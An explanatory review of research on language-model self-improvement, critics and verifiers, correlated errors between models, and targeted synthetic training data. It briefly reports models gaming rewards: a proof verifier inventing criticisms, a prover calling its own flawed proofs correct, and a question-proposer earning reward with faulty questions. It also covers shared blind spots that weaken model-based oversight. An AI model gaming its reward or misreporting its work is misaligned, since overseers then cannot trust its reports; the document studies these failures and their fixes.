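The gap starts at G₀ and shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where learning stops. By then, the uncertainty of the ordinary answers has fallen by α(G₀ − b/k)/(α − β), so a larger starting gap allows a larger total improvement.

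For example, suppose α is twice β and the gap settles at 1. If ordinary answers start with an uncertainty of 10 and selected answers with 6, uncertainty falls to 4 for ordinary answers and 3 for selected ones. If the selected answers start at 8 instead, uncertainty for ordinary answers falls only from 10 to 8, because the model has less to learn from its own selections.

Sun and colleagues chose these equations to describe the observed behaviour and did not derive them from how neural networks work. The curves fitted well for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, over ten rounds of training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% in competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% in school mathematics, although it was not given the answers.

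Replacing some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +3.4 points compared with self-training alone, depending on the model and the problems. It made little difference whether this outside data was added early, late or evenly throughout training.

The equations track confidence, which is related to accuracy but not the same. A confident error has very low uncertainty, so it scores very well by this measure. Training can therefore bring a model to the predicted limit without correcting such errors.

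### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) explains self-improvement as "sharpening". A model can produce many different answers to a question, some of which it would rate more highly than others. Self-training makes the highly rated answers more likely, so the model can give in one attempt the answer that it previously had to find by sampling many and choosing among them.

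Sharpening can produce large gains without adding new facts, because the right answer doesn't have to be the model's most common one. In the sudoku test, more than 90% of the largest model's answers were wrong, so a majority vote would usually have failed, but the model's judgements favoured the right answers. Training on those judgements should make correct solutions more common.

When the model's judgement favours a wrong answer, however, the same process makes that answer more common. In the trivia test, the model's judgement favoured right answers barely more than wrong ones, so sharpening could have improved its answers very little. Developers need either new information or a better judge to overcome this limit.

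### Training a critic on experts' marks

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge mathematical proofs better. An answer key isn't much help with proofs, because bad reasoning can lead to a right conclusion and many problems have no numerical answer. Models trained with answer keys often accepted obviously flawed proofs.

The training had five parts:

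1. **Marking proofs.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, and a model wrote proofs for them. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. **Training a verifier.** A model read each proof, listed its problems and gave it a mark. Reinforcement learning rewarded it with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its mark and s is the mathematicians' mark.
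3. **Checking the criticisms.** A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore also marked the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so inventing problems no longer paid.
4. **Training a prover to judge itself.** Another copy of the model learned to write proofs, with the verifier's marks as its reward. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then required it to assess each proof it wrote, and rewarded honest assessments.
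5. **Labelling new proofs automatically.** As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers used many runs of the verifier and meta-verifier to label these new proofs, then trained the verifier on them.

The reward in the fourth part was

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the prover accurately describes its flaws, and 0 if the prover calls it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

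In the fifth part, the verifier examines each proof many times. Whenever it reports a problem, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the problem is real. If the votes confirm enough of the reports that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If they confirm no reports, it gets a mark of 1. In unclear cases, the researchers could discard the proof or send it to a mathematician. This procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

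Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has a 20% chance of detecting a flaw and the checks are independent, at least one of 16 checks will detect it 97% of the time. But as with majority votes, more checks don't help if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, and training on the resulting label would reinforce the mistake.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. Mathematicians marked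 these solutions, so the results are better evidence of self-recognition than the team's other tests, many of which were marked by the model's own verifier.

The last two rounds used no human marking, but the verifier and meta-verifier that produced the automatic labels had both learned from mathematicians' marks. People had also chosen the problems and written the marking criteria.

### Learning to criticise from reference solutions

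Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a critic without asking people to mark any criticisms. Their method relies on mistakes being much easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, the reference solution to a problem and asked it to criticise an attempt. A second copy, the student, had to criticise the same attempt without seeing the solution.

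The student writes a critique, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for correctly judging whether the attempt is right. After training, the student works without reference solutions. The teacher and student are the same model, so the method doesn't need a stronger one, but the reference solutions supply a lot of ground truth.

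Wu and Raghunathan tested this on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems that it solved in less than 20% of attempts. They called the problems it failed in all 32 attempts "hardest" and the rest "hard". The model wrote a solution and revised it after each critique, for up to 20 rounds. With the trained critic, its final solution was correct for 27.4% of the hard problems and 5.5% of the hardest, up to twice as many as with an untrained critic. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, solved 17.8% and 2.7% without a critic.

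The difference was greater on science questions:

| Method | Hard questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained self-criticism | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with the trained critic | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, one attempt | 23.6% | 8.0% |

The untrained critic failed partly because its scores rose over successive rounds of revision while the accuracy of the solutions stayed about the same. When both critics accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained critic were three to five times as likely to be right.

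The content of the criticism mattered too. In one test on the hard mathematics problems, the researchers used the answer key to decide which solutions to reject and varied only the feedback. Feedback from an untrained critic raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with just saying that the solution seemed incorrect. Feedback from the trained critic added another 3.2 points.

Good criticism may also do more than sharpen. If it only sharpened, drawing new solutions and picking the best should work as well as revising one. But with equal computation, revision did better for the original model and for a model that had practised with the critic. It did worse for a model that had learned only to get its first attempt right, probably because that model had never learned to use feedback.

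Wu and Raghunathan next used the critic during training. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve, and trained it to revise its solutions in response to criticism. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain.

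They then removed the reference solutions to measure their effect. When the model criticised itself during this training, its first-attempt accuracy on both groups together rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained critic. Most of the first-attempt gain therefore did not require reference solutions. After 20 rounds of revision, the difference was larger, at 39.4% compared with 43.3%. Even without reference solutions, the model had outside help, because an answer key still determined the reward for its final answer.

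### Labels from a proof checker

A program can also supply the labels for training a critic. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote each proof in ordinary mathematical English and paired every step with a formal version. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and if one failed, the researchers labelled the matching English step and everything after it as wrong.

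A formal step can fail because of a coding mistake even when the mathematics is right, so a language model reviewed each failure and the researchers kept only those it attributed to the mathematics. This process produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, labelled without human marking.

The labels also contain errors. Another language model examined 60 of the failed steps from the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 26 to be sound. Some of these may be correct steps that Lean rejected for purely formal reasons. Lean is extremely reliable at checking formal proofs, but a language model has to judge how to turn its result into a label for the English proof.

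The labels were still useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on them and tested it on 200 other proofs, counting a proof only if the model labelled every step correctly. Its score rose from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% after the same amount of training on human-labelled solutions. The Lean-trained model also did better on three of four outside tests, but on ProcessBench, which asks for the first error in a solution, it scored 74.9 against 83.0 for the model trained on human labels.

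Current frontier models are good but not perfect at checking proofs without this special training. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 72% and 80% on the 200 proofs, though faulty labels may account for some of their apparent mistakes. On olympiad-level proofs with existing grades, Fable 5.1 scored highest, averaging 85% across correct and incorrect proofs. The small Lean-trained model scored 66%, up from 54% before training, where guessing would give 50%.

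## Do different models share the same blind spots?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't expose the error. Asking a second model helps only if it fails on different questions. When both give the same wrong answer, a developer who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will train on the error.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Any two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong option. In one dataset, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually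 more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Exam writers often include the answer that a common mistake would produce, so two unrelated models could both choose it.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these features. In the first dataset, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5 points. In the second, coming from the same company added about 7 points and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same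 answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their errors were independent, given their accuracies. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on about 65.3% of them (64% where both are right and 1.3% where both pick the same wrong option). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

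This trend may partly reflect faulty answer keys, which account for a larger share of a stronger model's apparent errors. When the key is wrong, two very accurate models would both give the correct answer and be marked as making the same error.

Models also favour similar models when they mark answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine showed this bias, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

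### Forecasts and estimates

Numerical answers show the size and direction of an error as well as whether two models share it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the known outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave almost like a single forecaster.

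That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Every model's error is calculated from the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If two forecasters chose probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. A better sign of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

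Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, deal with this problem more carefully. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 10,000 when the truth is 1,000 has an error of +1. Each error has three parts:

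error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on this question + the variation of this one answer

Averaging many answers from one model removes only the third part. The second part accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. A team of 30 copies therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single copy. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies had erred in random directions on each question.

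Different models shared much of the second part. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. Some of this correlation arose because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. With that trend removed, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked whether the answer key was at fault. They flagged 29 questions where the models' estimates were close together but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could check the correct value independently for four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys of this kind were not the main cause. The models were fairly small and ran with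 their reasoning modes off, so stronger models that reason first may do better.

### Four models and the world's scripts

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from different companies ten yes/no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered between 74.5% and 81.5% correctly. By Fukui's answer key, all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, compared with about five if their errors were independent.

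Some kinds of question were harder than others, which raises the number of scripts that all four models would get wrong by chance. The hardest was whether a script is used for religion, on which the models averaged 52% accuracy. Even if every question were that hard, independent errors would make all four models wrong on only about 16 of the 300 scripts, but all four were wrong on 75.

But many of these answers may be right. In all 75 cases, the models answered "yes" where the key has "no". Fukui's database classes the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as non-religious because their main uses were secular, but scribes used both extensively to copy Buddhist texts, as Fukui acknowledges. Other entries are doubtful too. The key lists Arabic and Japanese hiragana as having no diacritics, although Arabic has marks for short vowels and two small strokes turn "ka" into "ga" in hiragana.

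Without the religion questions, 97 unanimous errors remain, and some look genuine. All four models answered that consonants in Wancho, a script invented in India in 2001, carry a built-in vowel. Many Indian scripts work this way, but Wancho does not. The models probably made the same error because they had little information about Wancho and applied the regional pattern.

### Common text, hard questions or wrong labels?

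Fukui blames the text that all four models learned from. Wancho and coverage gaps in general fit this explanation, because models trained on much the same documents will lack many of the same rare facts. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. Models could have absorbed these biases from human writing, but five data points are too few to establish much.

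None of these studies varied the training text, so similar architectures and similar methods of training on human feedback could also explain the shared errors. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of documents and compare their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models err together simply because some questions are hard. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, so their disagreement measured its difficulty. Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same error rates as the models at each level of difficulty, but with independent errors. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. Difficulty explained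 only 7% of this gap with three difficulty levels and 13.5% with ten.

Pairs that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for models, however. A pair that people find easy might mislead every model, and a second model would then miss the first model's blind spot. The answer key was also a majority opinion, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

Wrong labels therefore explain much of the scripts result but little of the estimation result, and difficulty for humans explains little of Kohli's result. Shared training text is the most plausible remaining cause, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

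### False agreement

For someone using one model to check another, the practical question is how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and express it as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to their correlation.

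Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%:

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the claims that both models wrongly accept are among those the better model wrongly accepts. At that maximum, the second model adds nothing to the check. The two error rates are the same in every row, so you can't tell from them how useful a second model will be.

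Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for pairs drawn from 15 open models, using claims from five datasets. They determined each model's verdict in two ways, from its probability of answering "yes" when asked if the claim was true, and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

With the answers adjusted so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With one type of probe, this fell to 9.1%. Using probes made each check more accurate but did not make the two checks more independent. Nearly all the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Wrong labels probably don't explain the correlation, because the probes' errors were more correlated on simple, carefully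 written statements than on the dataset with the most doubtful labels.

### A minimum that needs no answer key

The formula requires an answer key to establish the error rates. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that some false agreement exists. They pair each claim with a contradictory one so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement must be at least this high.

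Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct answers.

The test therefore misses confident errors that the model makes consistently. With the tendency to say "yes" removed, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement in models' answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for probes. Training a model to avoid contradicting itself could lower the floor without reducing the errors it shares with another model.

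A developer also can't put a useful upper limit on false agreement without labels, because the models' verdicts alone can't rule out that every claim two models both accept is false. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false.

### Why a different family helps so little

A common precaution is to choose a checker from another company or model family. With one type of probe, this reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

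By the formula, if both models accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A checker from a different family can therefore easily lose the benefit of its independence by being slightly less accurate. In this study, two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which raised the cross-family figure.

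Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair's overlap on labelled examples than to judge it by which companies made the models. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Larger panels

Adding more models has similar limits. Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

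effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more such judges could raise that to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets its best member did better than the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

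Discussion doesn't necessarily help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let five copies of a model see each other's estimates and revise their own, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared hardly changed.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that returns one of several models' answers, such as a vote. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, such a method can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. A method that builds a new answer from several partly correct ones could in principle exceed this limit.

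Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time in two different ways, each with four equally likely outcomes. In the first case, either no model is wrong or exactly two are, with one outcome for each possible pair. In the second, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, with one outcome for each model. Errors are independent within every pair in both cases, but all three models are never wrong together in the first case and are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second.

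Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A faulty answer key or a grader that marks correct answers wrong would also make every model appear to fail, so even a few such cases among the 17 would noticeably lower the 5.2% figure.

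The format of the questions matters as well. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed 10 of the 79. With many models and only a few options, somebody is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share. (A panel of language models marked the written answers, so its own shared errors could have affected this figure.)

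### What a second model still catches

A second model exposes many errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement revealed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Some pairs, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Tan and colleagues compared, are much better at exposing confident errors.

In Kohli's results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and split on 681. The majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous questions and 63.1% of the split ones. A reviewer who checked every split question would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, compared with about 191 from checking the same number of questions at random. The other 29 were errors that all nine judges made, which would almost never happen if the judges erred independently.

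Disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. In Chen's tests on two general question sets, simple majority votes among three models scored lower on average than the best of the three, by 2 points on the easier set and 10 on the harder one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Votes among three different models of similar accuracy beat votes among three samples from the best single model, but by only 2.7 points on average. When correcting a model, it is safer to check disagreements with a person, a program or another source of ground truth than to settle them by vote. A teacher model that shares the student's error will reproduce it in the training data.

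A reviewer can also look for errors among the claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. In the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. Ranking by the more accurate probe's confidence alone worked slightly better, and a probe that was better at judging truth found shared errors better still. For finding errors that two models share, a more accurate checker is therefore more useful than another one of similar quality.

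## Does training data aimed at known weaknesses repair them?

A developer who has found a blind spot and obtained the right answers still has to train the model on them. Systems that automate this work mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Test the model on questions with known answers or marking criteria.
2. Group the failures, much as in slice discovery.
3. Have a language model write new examples for each group.
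4. Filter out the bad examples.
5. Train the model on the rest.
6. Test it again on questions that played no part in the training.

In LLM2LLM (2024), an early attempt, a teacher model wrote new examples similar to the training questions a smaller model got wrong. The smaller model then trained on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeated.

Extra practice in a subject can raise a model's score whichever questions it covers, so a higher score alone doesn't show that targeting helped. Suppose a model's score on tax questions rises from 40% to 50% after it trains on 1,000 examples aimed at its weaknesses. A second copy of the original model trains on 1,000 tax examples chosen at random, with answers from the same teacher, and reaches 47%. Targeting then accounts for only three of the ten points gained. To isolate its effect, a study has to compare targeted data with the same amount of untargeted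 synthetic data, and few studies do.

### From marking criteria to training data

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *CRAFT*. Their method starts from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. One criterion might require the answer to cite the controlling statute, and another to identify the right cash-flow figure before calculating a ratio. They used 629 finance prompts with 10,806 criteria and 532 legal prompts with 9,637.

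CRAFT first uses a language model to turn each criterion into a short description of the ability it tests. It then clusters these descriptions and groups the clusters under increasingly broad headings to form a six-level tree. A high branch might cover reasoning about regulations in general, while a lower one might cover the rules against cross-border tax avoidance.

The model under test then answers every prompt, and another model marks each answer against its criteria. A branch's score is the share of its criteria that the answers met. CRAFT searches the tree from the top down for branches that score below a threshold, which starts low and rises until there are enough weak branches. Each chosen branch must contain more than 30 criteria, and choosing one excludes the branches above and below it so that no weakness is counted twice.

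CRAFT's predecessor, *EvalTree* (2025), builds its tree from whole questions. A language model describes the ability each question requires, and EvalTree embeds the descriptions, clusters them repeatedly and has a model describe each group. The tree can show that the tested model does badly on cross-border tax questions, but not whether it cited the wrong rule or made an arithmetic mistake.

For each weak branch, a model writes 40 new prompts and a teacher model answers them, up to a total of about 1,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues compared these with equally large sets aimed at EvalTree's weak groups or built from randomly chosen prompts in the same domain. The teacher and the training settings stayed the same. They fine-tuned four open models and tested them on 13 separate benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law. These are the average scores:

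| Model and domain | Random data | EvalTree | CRAFT | CRAFT minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | +0.3 |
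| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | +4.1 |

CRAFT, which targets the requirements a model's answers failed to meet, beat random data in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average, though two of the four models account for nearly all of the gain. EvalTree, which targets the types of question a model fails, beat random data by only 0.7 points on average and did worse than random data in three cases.

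The averages also hide losses on some tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 12.7% on FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, when trained on CRAFT's data, compared with 21.8% when trained on random data. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5 with CRAFT's data and 48.8 with random data. CRAFT's average was still higher because of gains of 6 to 10 points on three classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial text, but random data would have been better for a developer who wanted the model to read company accounts.

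Some of these differences may come from the format of the answers. On bar exam questions with four options, Gemma-3-4B scored 15.8% after training on EvalTree's data, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. The model probably often failed to answer in the expected format.

Training on poorly chosen weaknesses may work less well than training on random data. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues took the same number of weak branches from one fixed level of the tree. On law, Qwen3-4B then averaged 47.8 or 49.0, depending on the level, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6 or 40.1, all below the random-data scores in the table. The comparison is rough, because CRAFT's scores differed by up to 2.6 points between the two experiments.

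The published error margins cover repeated answers from the same trained model, but not repeated training. Gupta and colleagues also don't report the models' scores before fine-tuning, or how well the trained models did on the weak branches. The results are good evidence that CRAFT chose better training data than chance, but they don't establish that it repaired the weaknesses it identified.

### How much does targeting add?

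PaDA-Agent, a system from Amazon's cloud division, allows a fuller calculation because its tests include the model without any synthetic data. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 examples per task, then took 50 of its errors on separate validation questions. (This is a different team from the two in earlier sections with a first author named Song.) PaDA-Agent groups the errors into two to ten patterns. For each pattern, Llama 3.3 70B writes a plan and new examples based on it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the examples and sends poor batches back. PaDA-Agent also writes examples from the model's training errors. The new examples add 50% to the training data.

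One of the baselines, AugGPT, rewords existing examples without regard to the model's errors. It received the same amount of synthetic data:

| Test | No synthetic data | AugGPT (untargeted) | PaDA-Agent (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 52.6% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 30.3% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 24.2% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
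| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 60.4% | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| Average | 41.4% | 46.3% | 49.9% |

PaDA-Agent raised the average score by about 8.5 points, while AugGPT raised it by 4.9 without any targeting. The remaining gain of about 3.6 points, a little over 40% of the total, could come from targeting or from other differences between the two systems. HellaSwag has four options per question, so the starting score of 24.2% is no better than guessing, and some of the large gain there may come from the model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. On the other three tests, AugGPT's rewording made little difference or lowered the score, while PaDA-Agent gained 2 to 3 points. Each test has about 500 questions, so chance could account for a difference of that size.

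Song and colleagues also removed only the error patterns from the system, which lowered its score by 3.8 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 points on the science questions.

The best available estimate is therefore that targeting known weaknesses adds about three or four points on average for small models, but results for individual models and tasks range from large gains to clear losses. In the one case where the total gain is known, targeting accounts for less than half of it.

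The training method can matter more than the choice of examples. *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected the questions that a model answered badly, along with similar questions from existing datasets. It then used preference training, which makes the correct answer more likely and the model's own wrong answer less likely. This raised Llama 2 7B's mathematics score from 34.1 to 39.2. Ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model only correct answers, lowered the score from 34.1 to 32.6 when applied to the filtered errors and similar questions. General ability hardly changed with either method.

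### Searching for failures and practising on them

A system can also train the model that looks for failures. In ReverseGen, described in *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2024), a "proposer" model writes questions for a target model and is rewarded during training for those the target answers badly. These questions become the basis of new training data for the target. The search needs no human annotation, but the proposer has to be trained, and the target has to answer many questions to provide the reward. The proposer can also earn that reward with faulty questions.

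Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, take the failures from reinforcement learning itself. SwS stands for "self-aware weakness-driven problem synthesis", but the awareness consists of a record of which problems the model got wrong according to an answer key. The steps are:

1. Train the model for 200 steps on mathematics problems with known answers. A problem counts as a weakness if the model never gets it right in half of its attempts and its success rate is falling.
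2. Have Llama 3.3 70B list the concepts behind these problems, such as "distance in three-dimensional space", and write new problems that combine them.
3. Remove problems that other models judge to be poor.
4. Have a reasoning model solve each problem several times, and keep the problem if at least half of the answers agree. The most common answer becomes the label.
5. Keep problems that the model being trained solves in roughly 25% to 75% of its attempts.
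6. Train for another 600 steps on the old and new problems together.

SwS divides the new problems among categories in proportion to their failure rates:

share of category D = F(D) / sum of F over all categories

If the model fails on 30% of geometry problems, 20% of intermediate algebra and 10% of number theory, these categories receive half, a third and a sixth of the new problems.

The procedure discards most of the problems it generates. For the largest model, 1,905 of the 17,545 original problems counted as weaknesses. Liang and colleagues set a budget of one million new problems for each model. The quality check alone removed 78% of the problems that reached it, and about 40,000 problems went into the final training.

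The average score over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 56.7 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 60.7 to 68.4 for one with 32 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only 2.5 points. These averages are noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and the models attempted each problem only once. Liang and colleagues also ran those two benchmarks 32 times. With these steadier figures, the gains are 8.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

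The baseline models trained for equally long on the original problems alone, so this comparison doesn't show whether targeted problems help more than other new problems would. A more direct test added 40,000 existing problems from a large collection, chosen either for their similarity to the model's failures or at random. Training on the targeted selection worked better. The model quickly learned to solve the random problems, and further training on them then had no benefit.

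Liang and colleagues also found some direct evidence of repair when they retested the 7-billion-parameter model on the original problems it had consistently failed. Training with the synthetic problems let it solve up to 20% more of them than training on the original set alone. The largest gain was in intermediate algebra, while the gains in geometry and precalculus were about 5%.

However, the fifth step removes any new problem that the model always gets wrong, so SwS can correct a confident error only indirectly, through related problems that the model sometimes solves.

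The same step helps catch wrong labels. In one experiment, the teacher was generally weaker than the model it taught, and it was right 80.6% of the time on 500 problems with known answers. Taking its most common answer raised this to 85.4%. Keeping only problems where more than half of its answers agreed left 444 problems, with 94.4% of the labels correct. Requiring the student to reach the same answer in at least a quarter of its attempts left 407 problems, with 97.5% correct. The student improved after training on this teacher's labels, for example from 63.2% to 74.6% in precalculus. However, the filter discards the problems on which teacher and student disagree most, including some where the student makes its worst errors.

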